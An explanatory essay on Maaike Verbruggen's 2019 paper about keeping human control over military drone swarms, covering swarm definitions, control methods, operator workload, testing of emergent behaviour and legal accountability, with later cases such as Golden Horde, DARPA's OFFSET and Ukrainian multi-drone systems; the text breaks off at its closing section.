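# Maaike Verbruggen on human control over military drone swarms

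## The paper and what it counts as a swarm

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that communicate and coordinate to pursue a common goal. An operator steers the group as a whole instead of piloting each machine. Armed forces hope that many cheap machines working together will search large areas or overwhelm air defences in ways that a few expensive ones cannot. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), published in December 2019 by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, an EU-backed network of research institutes, examines how much control people can keep over swarms. Verbruggen argues that several of the features that attract armed forces to swarms also make swarms hard to control.

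Maaike Verbruggen worked on emerging military technologies at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) until 2017. When she wrote the paper, she was a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writing a thesis on military innovation in artificial intelligence, according to SIPRI's profile *Maaike Verbruggen*. She wrote for EU policymakers as a new European Commission took office. Her stated aims were to explain how swarms work and why people struggle to control them, to describe the swarm research the EU was funding, and to warn the officials and companies involved of the problems ahead. She thought that engineers who study robot swarms and people who plan military ones had little contact, and she used the paper to bring the engineers' findings to the planners. The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones.

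### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Verbruggen treats a swarm as a way of arranging machines rather than a kind of machine, and defines it by internal communication and coordination. The members, or nodes, are usually simple and alike, but they can differ, and a swarm can include a crewed aircraft or fixed sensors on the ground. If an attacker sends many drones at once but they do not coordinate with each other, she calls the result a "proto-swarm".

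Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, found no agreed definition of a swarm. Some experts would accept two machines as a swarm, while others want at least forty.

In *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published fourteen months after the paper, Verbruggen (2021) went through several cases that the press had called swarms. The drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was clearly not a swarm, because its 1,218 drones, then a world record, flew a set pattern without interacting. In the autumn of 2020, Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for six weeks over Nagorno-Karabakh with drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. Commentators called these swarms too, but Verbruggen replied that the drone formations then used in battle followed pre-set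 programs or were remotely controlled. She said much the same of a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, in which operators had flown several drones remotely at the same time.

The American Perdix test is harder to classify. A military aircraft released 103 very small drones, which worked out their own flight paths in the air. (Verbruggen dates the test to 2017, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli to 2016.) When the Air Force asked for a flight plan for each drone, planners had to learn to think in terms of a "box" of airspace where the group could move freely. Verbruggen accepted that the drones made decisions without human help, but held that the project had not produced a fully fledged swarm and that the displays so far were proto-swarms at best.

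That verdict is stricter than her own 2019 definition, which required only internal coordination, such as drones adjusting their formation to one another in flight. Under the 2021 article's definition, a true swarm must also use artificial intelligence, adapt to its surroundings and work out a strategy. A group of drones can therefore meet the 2019 definition years before it meets the 2021 one, which matters to anyone trying to date the arrival of swarms.

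Both tests are also hard to apply from outside. The coordination is in the software, and drones flying separate pre-set paths can look just like drones that are exchanging messages. Verbruggen conceded that the distinction is blurry, since one application can now send commands to many drones at once without the drones communicating with each other. She thought the 2019 drone attacks by Yemeni rebels were probably carried out this way. She had the same difficulty when she listed European research projects for the paper's annex, *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65* (2019), because she could not tell whether some of them involved a swarm or just a team of robots.

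### Four ways to organise one

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways of organising a swarm. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, had described the same four in 2015 in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The four ways differ in who assigns the work. Suppose an operator sends forty drones to find a missile launcher hidden in a wooded valley.

Under centralised control, the operator gives the order to one drone, the leader. The leader's software divides the valley into strips, assigns one to each drone, collects the reports and sends the nearest drones back to anything suspicious. The other drones only fly and look, and they communicate with each other only through the leader. If the enemy shoots the leader down, the search stops unless the designers have provided for another drone to take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe schemes in which the drone with the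 lowest tail number or the highest altitude becomes the new leader, though this works only if that drone has the equipment to lead.

In hierarchical coordination, the operator, or a leader at the top, gives each squad leader a part of the valley, and each squad leader divides that part among its own drones. A squad can react quickly to what it finds, and a break in communications is less likely to stop the whole search. But orders take longer to reach all the drones as the group grows, so this arrangement suits small groups best.

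A swarm coordinated by consensus has no leader. The operator broadcasts the task to all forty drones, which divide it among themselves by voting or by auction. In an auction, a drone that detects a heat source alerts the others, they send bids based on their distance and remaining battery, and the drone with the best bid takes a closer look. The operator chooses the valley and what to search for, and the bidding determines which drone goes where.

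In emergent coordination, each drone follows a few local rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours, heading for ground that none of them has covered, and moving closer when a neighbour starts to circle. There is no auction, nobody assigns the strips, and no drone holds a plan of the search. The pattern of coverage comes from these reactions combined, much as a flock of starlings turns without a lead bird. If the drones can see one another, they may not need to exchange messages. But an engineer who knows the design of every drone may still be unable to predict how the forty will move.

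Verbruggen groups the four in pairs. Centralised swarms, which have a leader or a chain of leaders, find good-enough solutions quickly, and planners can predict their behaviour more easily. They also depend on their leaders, need heavy computation and distribute orders slowly. Decentralised swarms, which coordinate by consensus or by emergence, are easier to enlarge and have no single point of failure. They can work with little bandwidth and are good at finding new solutions. But each drone acts on local information, so drones at one end of the valley may keep searching after those at the other end have found the launcher.

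Many roboticists would not call a centralised group a swarm. Dorigo and Birattari (2007), in *Swarm intelligence*, included decentralised control and self-organisation in their definition of the field, and an encyclopedia article from IRIDIA, a robotics laboratory in Brussels, rules out leaders. Verbruggen knew of the objection but included centralised groups because policy debates usually do. Some roboticists have since moved towards her usage. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a perspective article from IRIDIA, argues that a rigid definition has narrowed the field's applications and that a swarm should use centralised components where they help.

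Her choice is reasonable for a policy paper, since an army will hardly care whether its drones meet an academic definition. But it can mislead readers, because her most serious warnings concern decentralised swarms, especially emergent ones. A reader who applies them to every group of drones with a lead aircraft will overestimate the danger. Real designs also mix the types. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm that shares data by consensus while following a leader along its route.

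### Two levels of autonomy

Verbruggen distinguishes two relationships in a swarm, one between the human and the swarm and another between each node and the swarm as a whole. In her view, swarms therefore fit badly on the single scale often used in debates about autonomous machines, which runs from a person approving every action to the machine acting alone.

If the forty drones were armed, an officer might approve each target and leave the drones to settle by auction which of them attacks, from where and when. Alternatively, a lead drone might dictate every movement of the rest, with no officer approving anything. The first arrangement gives a human more control over targets but also gives the individual drones more freedom, so a single score would hide one fact or the other. A regulator who asks only whether a human approved the strike therefore learns only part of what happened. The manner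 of an attack can matter as much as the choice of target if there are civilians near the approach route.

The number of drones adds to the difficulty, because one person cannot fly forty of them. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, wrote in presenting Scharre's article that human control has to move from the individual drones to the group as a swarm grows.

### What the advantages cost

The paper's central trade-off is between resistance to jamming and predictability. An enemy can jam the radio links between operator and drones by drowning the signals in noise. A decentralised swarm relies less on those links, so it resists jamming better, which makes it the most promising kind for a battlefield. But it is also less predictable than a centralised swarm, so an army that chooses a swarm for its resistance to jamming is likely to get one whose actions its own officers find harder to foresee.

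Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reached a similar conclusion by ranking several control architectures on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's ability to intervene. None ranked best on all five. The rankings are their own judgements, not measurements, but they show why the right choice depends on the mission. A commander trying to swamp air defences may prioritise speed and resilience, while predictability may matter more in an attack on softer targets.

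The second trade-off is between price and capability. Verbruggen notes that European armed forces had spent decades buying better but fewer weapons, until most could afford only a handful of each. Cheap drones could let them buy in large numbers again. But a cheap drone has weaker sensors, radios and processors, and fitting better ones adds the weight and cost that the buyer wanted to avoid. Laboratory research supports her point. *Towards applied swarm robotics* reports that the small robots swarm researchers commonly use have noisy sensors and unreliable motors, and that researchers often simplify the task to suit them. In many experiments on "foraging", which is meant to involve collecting objects and carrying them home, the robots don't carry anything. Military drones are better equipped than these robots, so the experiments don't show how large the problem would be for a military swarm.

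### Human control, and the narrower term Verbruggen avoids

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014, states have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Diplomats there call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. By 2019, swarms had come up only in passing. According to the chair's summary of a 2016 meeting, with swarms of LAWS "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained".

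Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for regulating these weapons. States might, for example, commit to keeping people in a significant role when a weapon selects and attacks targets. Verbruggen sees the idea's growing popularity as a sign of growing agreement that control means more than pressing the button. Its supporters still disagree about what "meaningful" requires and what people must control. Some scholars use the phrase to mean a person's role in the decision, some the stages of an attack at which a person can step in, and others a legal or moral principle that keeps someone responsible. Russia objected that the concept politicised the talks, and the United States found it divisive.

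Verbruggen therefore writes of "human control", by which she means how far people influence the outcome of a mission in line with the commander's intent. The broader term lets her include unarmed swarms, for good reasons. A surveillance swarm can supply the information that leads to a deadly strike, or stray across a border and look like an attack. Operators have the same trouble steering unarmed swarms as armed ones, and research on unarmed swarms helps whoever later builds armed ones. The broad term allows her to show that people lose influence as a swarm becomes more decentralised, but it sets no threshold for how much influence is enough, and negotiators in Geneva need one.

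### A forecast, and a reason not to wait for it

In 2019 Verbruggen wrote that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away". She gave no method for the estimate, but it reflected the state of the research. Developers were still proving concepts and building prototypes, and most tests took place in simulations or laboratories. The few outdoor demonstrations relied on good communications and external positioning systems, and used simple surroundings or small swarms. Her caution has held up well for civilian robots, since *Towards applied swarm robotics* still found no commercial or industrial deployment in June 2025. Military systems in use in 2025 and 2026 are a harder test, and whether they contradict her forecast depends partly on which of her two definitions of a swarm one applies.

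Her case for acting early holds whatever the date, because once a government has committed money, time and reputations to a defence project, it is unlikely to change or cancel it over a problem raised at the end. International law also requires states to review a new weapon while they are still studying or developing it. Verbruggen later described how this makes arms control difficult, since negotiators cannot easily predict what a technology will do until armies use it widely, and by then it is much harder to regulate.

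## How one operator steers a swarm, and what gets in the way

An officer with forty drones searching a valley cannot fly them one by one, and so has to command the group in some other way. Verbruggen describes four ways to do this, which she takes from *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of how people and robot swarms work together.

### Four ways to give an order

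The simplest method is to choose from a playbook, a set of pre-programmed group behaviours. The operator selects "spread out" or "gather here", every drone switches to the matching algorithm, and the group carries on alone until the next choice. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing playbooks when Verbruggen wrote, and she expected them to become the most common way of controlling swarms in battle. Playbooks require little radio communication, but the operator must be able to tell which behaviour fits the situation. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people had to decide whether a simulated swarm would cover more ground by dispersing or by gathering. Over fifty trials, their accuracy rose from 60% to only 80%.

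An officer can also change the swarm's parameters, for instance by telling the drones to keep thirty metres apart instead of ten. Each drone then adjusts its distance to its neighbours, and the group spreads out. In swarms that vote or hold auctions, the officer can change how readily a drone goes along with the others. But a new setting can make the group form a different pattern. Kolling and colleagues cite a model of animal groups with three distances, at which each animal turns away from its neighbours, lines up with them or moves towards them. Depending on those distances, the same rules produce a loose cluster, a rotating ring or a group moving in parallel. Engineers therefore set most parameters during development, and few researchers have tested what happens when an operator changes them during a mission.

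A third way is to direct one or more selected drones and let the rest respond to them. The operator can fly a leader continuously, which requires a fast link and up-to-date information about the swarm, or send it occasional messages. Verbruggen warns that this gets harder as the swarm grows, although Kolling and colleagues report one study in which it worked reasonably well with larger groups, in a task without obstacles. Operators had better control when the other drones could recognise the leader. When the drones' sensors were poor, however, it worked better to have several leaders that the others couldn't recognise shift the average heading of their neighbours.

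Finally, the officer can change the surroundings the drones react to, usually by adding things that exist only in software. A virtual "pheromone" marks ground as worth searching or already searched, a beacon triggers a behaviour in nearby drones, and a simulated predator drives them away. The signals stay in place, so the officer does not have to repeat orders. Researchers have used virtual pheromones to steer up to 50,000 simulated robots. But the officer has to foresee how the drones will react. In a foraging experiment, untrained people did worse when they placed beacons than when they picked the same behaviours from a list.

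Most of these methods work indirectly because only individual drones can receive an order. To turn the swarm north, the officer changes something that affects individual drones, and whether the swarm turns depends on how they react to one another. A playbook gives the officer a button for the behaviour of the whole group, but Verbruggen points out that engineers usually build such behaviours by trial and error, changing the drones' algorithms a little at a time until the group does what they want. The officer who presses the button is relying on the valley being enough like the places where the engineers ran those trials.

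### Whose intentions a playbook carries

Verbruggen explains a second reservation about playbooks through two American air-defence systems. Before a mission with the naval system Aegis, commanders write a doctrine that limits what it may do in particular situations, and someone must insert a physical key before the ship can fire a missile. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose between pre-programmed modes on a display. Drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, she reports the argument that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers.

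Playbooks resemble Patriot in this respect. An officer can pick a play but cannot write a new one during a mission, and every option may be wrong if something happens that the designers did not foresee. But an army could let commanders prepare or restrict the plays before each mission, as Aegis crews do with their doctrine.

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme for bombs that coordinate in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explained that the weapons could use only an approved list of plays, which they switched on or off when certain conditions arose. The designers wrote the plays, but a mission planner could limit how the weapons used them by loading rules of engagement beforehand.

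The first flight test took place in December 2020. Verbruggen wrote two months later that the mission failed because "the wrong target was bombed". According to AFRL, an F-16 released two bombs, which made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using their rules, they determined that the jammer was not the most important target and identified the two that were. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location. AFRL's commander, Heather Pringle, told Defense News that the flight plan on board could not accept updates from the bombs' own processor (*US Air Force's 'Golden Horde' swarming munitions program to get second chance*).

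Verbruggen was right that the bombs missed the targets they were supposed to hit. Her wording suggests that the swarming software chose badly, but on the Air Force's account it chose as intended, and the connection between that choice and the steering failed. This is a much more ordinary fault, and it would have been just as dangerous in a bomb flying alone.

In the last test of the series, six bombs flew together and a ground station sent them a new high-priority target after release (AFRL, 2021). That weakens Verbruggen's worry that people will have few chances to redirect a swarm after launch, at least when the radio link works.

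### One order on its way to the swarm

Suppose the officer now wants to move the search from the south end of the valley to the north. The officer first needs to know what the drones are doing, which is hard to tell from a map full of moving dots. Operators tend to judge a swarm by its shape and position, which do not always show how well it is performing. If the drones are deciding something by vote, the officer cannot tell from the map how close they are to agreement.

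Sending the operator more data will not necessarily help. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators steered a swarm around a search area while receiving the position of one robot at a time, the swarm's centre and average heading, or the position of every robot. People who received the centre and average heading did as well as those who received every position, so a simple display may be enough for that task. But an officer responsible for armed drones also needs to notice when a single drone strays towards a farmhouse, and an average can hide that.

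The officer's workload comes next. Verbruggen argues that each added drone makes a swarm harder to follow, partly because the number of possible interactions grows so fast. Kolling and colleagues put it differently. They ask how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*, and borrow the notation that computer scientists use for the cost of a calculation:

- If each robot works independently and needs its own share of attention, effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). A person who must approve every weapon release separately is in this position.
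- If one order serves the whole group, such as drawing a search area on a map, effort stays the same however many robots there are, written O(1). This works only if the robots can avoid collisions and divide the work without help.
- If the operator has to manage the robots' dependence on one another, as when several push the same box, effort grows faster than *n*.

More drones need not mean more work if the software handles the coordination. Real missions often fall between the first two cases, because the officer has to split the swarm or give its parts different orders. Verbruggen's claim is too general as it stands, although people do tend to find larger swarms more demanding, according to research reviewed in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026). The review adds that no single maximum swarm size holds for every task and interface.

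Their own two experiments, with 34 people recruited online, tested how changes in a swarm's size affect the person watching it. Participants watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones, named the colour of one that vanished and rated their mental workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones, people generally found the next clip at least as demanding as when the size had stayed the same. This effect disappeared after larger changes, but people made more mistakes when the swarm had suddenly grown by eight or more. The effects of small changes were modest, and software could flag a missing drone anyway. Still, armies value swarms because they can keep working after losing a few drones, and these results suggest that such losses may not reduce the workload of the person watching.

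Too little work also causes problems. An operator who only supervises can get bored and stop paying attention. If something then goes wrong, the operator has to work out what the swarm is doing before stepping in, and may not have time to do that properly.

The order then has to reach the drones. Constant updates from forty drones use a lot of bandwidth, and passing them through a leader saves some of it but adds delay, especially with several layers of leaders. The officer may therefore see where the drones were some time ago, and the order will reach them later still. The drones then need time to coordinate and take up their new positions.

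### When it is better to wait

Because of this last delay, Verbruggen's paper offers the odd advice that an operator may do better by leaving a swarm alone. Suppose the forty drones have partly split into two clusters, with a few stragglers between them. The officer orders them to regroup, sees no improvement on the map for a while, and repeats the order twice. Each repetition can disturb drones still responding to the previous order, and some of the stragglers may drift off on their own. The swarm ends up in more pieces than before, although the first order might have worked if the officer had waited.

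Verbruggen cites *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of waiting. The idea reverses the usual assumption that robots working independently perform worse the longer the operator ignores them.

The same team described its experiment in a companion paper, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around an open 100-by-100-metre area to look for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the group together helped. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading or apply "constraints", which made robots move apart when too close and together when too far apart.

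The researchers designed the swarm so that the operator had a reason to wait between orders. Each robot misread the ordered heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with those of its neighbours. Each new heading brought the errors back, and the averaging had to start again.

Every participant did the task three times, once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. With the delay, people waited twenty seconds to see the effect of an order.

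| Condition | Targets found | Orders given | Connectivity of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

The figures are averages, and a higher connectivity score means a more tightly linked swarm. The delay made people give fewer orders, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence for neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets under delay, so the better cohesion did not make up for the late information. The predictive display eliminated most of this loss just by extending each robot's current path in a straight line. The remaining difference from the condition without delay was not statistically significant, though an experiment with 21 participants could easily have missed a small difference.

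The results do not support Verbruggen's regrouping example. Repeated changes of heading reduced the swarm's cohesion, while the order that pulled the robots together improved it. People who used that order more often generally had better-connected swarms, though their robots strayed further from the intended heading. The principle still holds, but an officer who took the example literally could draw the wrong lesson.

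Operators can also learn when to wait. Kolling and colleagues describe a later study in which people had to choose the best moment to switch a swarm from one formation to another. With practice, their timing came close to the best, and a display that showed more than the robots' movements seemed to help. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit missions that require constant control or quick decisions, which would rule out many military uses. Training and better displays make that conclusion less sweeping, but they don't help much when the officer has to call off an attack at once.

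### One commander and a hundred robots

The best test of Verbruggen's claim about workload came two years after her paper, in the OFFSET programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude without qualification that one person can.

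The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload using data from body-worn sensors and a noise meter. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were above the threshold for overload, which amounts to about half an hour in seventeen hours.

The result is impressive, but it rests on two commanders who had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The researchers also took the visual part of the workload from a model instead of measuring it, which is a real weakness because the job consists largely of looking at a virtual world. They had trained the algorithm on a different task, in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

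The commanders also had a lot of help. A central software dispatcher turned their orders into instructions for each robot and could choose suitable robots nearby. The team had prepared mission plans in advance, so a commander could start a whole phase with one signal. Oregon State University, where Adams works, quotes her comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. Other people changed the batteries and revived drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. Another OFFSET team, which describes its system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles, and its swarm commander did not command the robots directly.

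OFFSET therefore shows that a hundred robots need not overwhelm one person. It fits the case in which one order serves many robots and software does the rest. But the dispatcher made this largely a centralised swarm, and Verbruggen worried most about decentralised ones. A low workload also doesn't prove that the commander was in control. Someone who accepts whatever the dispatcher proposes will have little work, and the overload figure cannot show whether that person would have noticed a bad proposal.

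### Ukraine, and the forecast of 2019

By late 2026, Ukrainian units were using group control at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Multi-drone control* (2026), describes a system for delivering cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for all the drones, which take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

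This is a sensible division of labour. Verbruggen feared the moment when a bored supervisor suddenly has to take over, but here the operator knows when that moment will come. The operator must still attend to each drone separately in the final minutes, so the work at that stage grows with the size of the group. The arrangement also does not meet the 2019 definition of a swarm, because the ministry describes central route planning and a shared control screen but does not mention the drones coordinating with one another. Verbruggen would probably call it a proto-swarm or a multi-robot system.

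Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has gone in the same direction with armed aircraft. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the unit assigns a whole raid to one operator because Ukraine is short of people. If one pilot can handle five aircraft, software has taken over much of the flying, but the aircraft don't necessarily coordinate with each other as a swarm would. The shortage still matters for human control because it gives an army a reason to keep giving each operator more aircraft.

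Drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer have a better claim to be called a swarm. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used the software in attacks in which a few drones decided among themselves when to strike. Although the groups are small, drones that coordinate in this way meet Verbruggen's 2019 definition. They probably don't meet her stricter 2021 definition, because agreeing on the timing of an attack falls well short of working out a strategy.

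Her forecast that operational military swarms were "a few decades away" was therefore wrong by the definition she used at the time, since the first ones appeared about six years later. It may still prove right for the large decentralised swarms that worried her most, because neither the Ukrainian systems nor the OFFSET exercise is an example of one working in combat. Her prediction about playbooks was more accurate. Golden Horde and OFFSET both relied on prepared plays, and the people who ran them compared the method to American football.

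## Emergent behaviour and meaningful human control

A flock of starlings can turn together without a leader. Suppose each bird follows three rules: it turns away from neighbours that are too close, lines up with those a little further off and moves towards distant ones. If a bird at the edge swerves to escape a hawk, the nearest birds change direction to match it, their neighbours match them, and the turn spreads through the flock, even though there is no rule for how the flock as a whole should move.

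Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among the members of a group and with their surroundings, without anyone having programmed it into any one member. Verbruggen counts it among the main benefits of swarms because it lets simple machines do complicated work. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for telling which rule for a single drone will produce which behaviour in the group.

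The forty drones searching the valley show how this can go wrong. One of their rules is to move closer when a neighbour starts to circle, which helps if the neighbour has found the missile launcher. But suppose a drone circles over a bonfire. Two neighbours join it, and their circling attracts others. Soon most of the swarm is above the bonfire and the rest of the valley goes unsearched, even though every drone has followed its program correctly.

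### Why testing each drone is not enough

Before an army accepts a weapon, engineers should verify that it meets its specification and validate that it serves its intended purpose. They can do both for a single drone, but a drone tested alone has no neighbours to follow, so all forty could pass individually without anyone discovering the bonfire problem.

Testing the whole group is harder because it can be in so many states. Suppose each drone is in one of four states: searching, circling, returning or out of action. Two drones then have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, and *n* drones have 4ⁿ. The number of pairs of drones, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows much more slowly.

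| Drones | Pairs of drones | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

If each drone had only four possible states, a computer that checked a billion joint states a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all for twenty drones and 38 million years for forty. Real drones have far more than four states each, because they also differ in position, speed and battery charge.

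Verbruggen writes that the number of possible interactions in a swarm grows exponentially, and calls this the "state space explosion problem". This confuses the number of interactions with the number of joint states. The number of joint states does grow exponentially, but doubling a swarm from ten to twenty drones only about quadruples the number of pairs. (The number of possible subgroups also grows exponentially, but drones that react only to their neighbours will never form most of them.) Software can easily track the 780 pairs in a swarm of forty drones, but nobody can test all of the swarm's joint states.

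Nobody needs to test them all, however. If the drones are identical and only the number in each state matters, forty drones have only 12,341 combinations. This shortcut fails when it matters which drone is where, for instance because one is over a farmhouse.

Engineers can also establish some facts about a swarm by checking its individual drones. If the software on each drone reliably prevents it from firing outside a set area, the swarm cannot fire outside that area, however the drones interact. But a rule that each drone may attack only one vehicle does not stop all forty from attacking the same one. Verbruggen's statement that nobody can verify a swarm's behaviour from the programming of its nodes is therefore too broad, though it is true of emergent patterns like the crowd above the bonfire.

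Engineers rely mostly on simulations and laboratory tests to study emergent behaviour, but these leave out much of the noise and changing conditions that make it unpredictable. Verbruggen explains that mathematical models of whole swarms have similar weaknesses. Real drones don't all act at the same moment or know the state of the whole group, and designers deliberately add some randomness so that they don't all do the same thing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli want realistic tests that include what an enemy might do, but even a good laboratory is expensive. They mention the Robotarium, a 67-square-metre laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where researchers can upload programs and watch real robots run them.

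When a test reveals an error, engineers may struggle to reproduce it. For the bonfire problem, they would need similar positions, timing and random choices. A simulator can store and replay these, but outdoors the wind and sensor noise will be different the next time. Recording every decision a drone makes, which Verbruggen mentions as a possible safeguard for weapons in general, would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but not predict how often it will happen again.

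Verbruggen concedes that verifying a swarm is "not fundamentally impossible" and that research may solve the problem. Experts disagree about how predictable swarms are. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, some participants in the 2016 Geneva talks called autonomous swarms inherently unpredictable, while other experts think people can predict simple group behaviour but not its details. For example, an officer might know that forty drones will cover a valley within an hour, but not which of them will pass over a particular farmhouse.

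### From unpredictability to weak control

Verbruggen does not set out her argument in numbered steps, but it comes down to this:

1. What an emergent swarm does depends on interactions among the drones and with their surroundings, as well as on each drone's program.
2. Tests can cover only a small share of those interactions.
3. The operator therefore cannot reliably foresee what the swarm will do after an order.
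4. People control a weapon only as far as they can foresee what it will do or correct it in time.
5. People therefore have weak control over an emergent swarm.

The first step follows from the definition of emergence. The second is true of tests, although engineers can sometimes prove what they cannot test, as with the firing boundary. The third is too strong for many missions. In an unarmed search, it hardly matters which drone finds the launcher or what route it takes, so the officer needs to foresee only the general result. If the drones are armed, the officer needs to foresee more than that, because the route and the timing can determine who is killed.

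The fourth step still allows the operator to correct the swarm when it does something unexpected. Verbruggen cites a 2013 review of swarm robotics by Manuele Brambilla and colleagues for the claim that this may fail too, and that an operator may be unable to abort the mission of a swarm that behaves dangerously. Emergence alone is a poor explanation for such a failure, because each drone can obey an order to stop and land without coordinating with the others. The order is more likely to fail because the enemy is jamming the radio or because the operator notices the problem too late. The claim is more convincing about redirecting a swarm than about stopping one, because the effect of an order to leave one target alone and carry on searching depends on how the drones react to one another.

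Hälterlein (2025), a media scholar at Paderborn University, makes a more sweeping version of the argument in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, an article based mainly on American military documents and the literature on swarm robotics. He uses "swarm" only for groups that organise themselves. He argues that engineers who copy natural swarms copy their risks along with their advantages, and that neither a human supervisor nor prior programming can eliminate the danger of unintended attacks. That is true, but no weapon is free of that danger, and the article has no test data on how large it is for swarms. A government deciding whether to use a swarm needs to know whether the risk is low enough for a particular mission.

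### Misreadings, unlawful attacks and blame

If operators have trouble understanding their own swarm, an opponent will have more. On 26 November 2019 the White House went into lockdown after a slow-moving "blob" appeared on radar. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a flock of birds as one possible but unconfirmed explanation. A government that sees something similar near its border during a crisis may take it for an attack.

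Some of this danger comes with any drone. A single aircraft can cross a border by mistake, and the other side often can't tell whether it is armed. An emergent swarm can also change formation for reasons unrelated to the commander's intentions. A surveillance swarm that bunches together in a strong wind might look as if it were preparing to attack. Verbruggen expects even more trouble when two emergent swarms meet, because each becomes part of the other's surroundings and neither army can have tested the combination. The risk is plausible, but she cites no case in which a swarm escalated a conflict. The accidents she lists (crashes, friendly fire and civilian deaths) can happen with any armed drone, but one faulty interaction in a swarm could involve many drones at once.

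Her main legal concern is the duty to take precautions in attack. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

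Usually a legal adviser assesses an attack before launch, and the pilot or drone operator checks again before firing. Verbruggen argues that this second check is harder with a swarm because its sensors are simple and its information may arrive late. The same applies to a single cheap drone with a bad radio link. A problem more specific to swarms is that the group may work out its own way of carrying out the attack. The legal adviser's approval of a strike on a vehicle from an empty field may not cover a strike from across a crowded market.

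The duty to cancel also makes it important to know when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when someone activates the autonomous weapon, because anything in the area that fits its target description is in danger from then on. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. On the first view, a two-hour armed search is a single attack, and the officer must be ready to call it off throughout.

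Verbruggen's other legal concern is the debris from downed drones. An enemy will probably shoot some down, and their unexploded warheads could kill civilians long afterwards. Wreckage can also pollute land or make it unusable. She treats this as a possible breach of the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. It fits better under the duty to minimise incidental harm, since crashed drones are not aimed at civilians. Shells and ordinary drones also leave explosives behind, but a swarm may leave more because its designers expect to lose some of the drones.

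Verbruggen points out that people usually think of responsibility in terms of one person in full control of one machine. An operator of forty machines that coordinate among themselves may feel less responsible for the result, yet the armed forces will still hold that operator accountable when something goes terribly wrong. She insists that people must remain fully accountable for what such weapons do, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who could not fully control them. Excusing the operator may leave nobody to answer for the deaths, even if the operator could not have prevented them.

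Part of the responsibility can lie further up the chain of command. An officer who sends an unpredictable swarm into a village can answer for that choice, as can the official who approved the swarm after inadequate tests, even if the operator could do little after launch. Including them makes the blame fairer, but can also spread it so thinly that nobody feels responsible. Boulanin and colleagues warn of this when many people share control over an autonomous weapon. The dilemma extends beyond swarms, but a swarm makes it harder to trace a death to one person's decision.

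### What meaningful human control would require

For autonomous weapons in general, Boulanin and colleagues propose that the user must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have in the place where it is used, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each specific attack.

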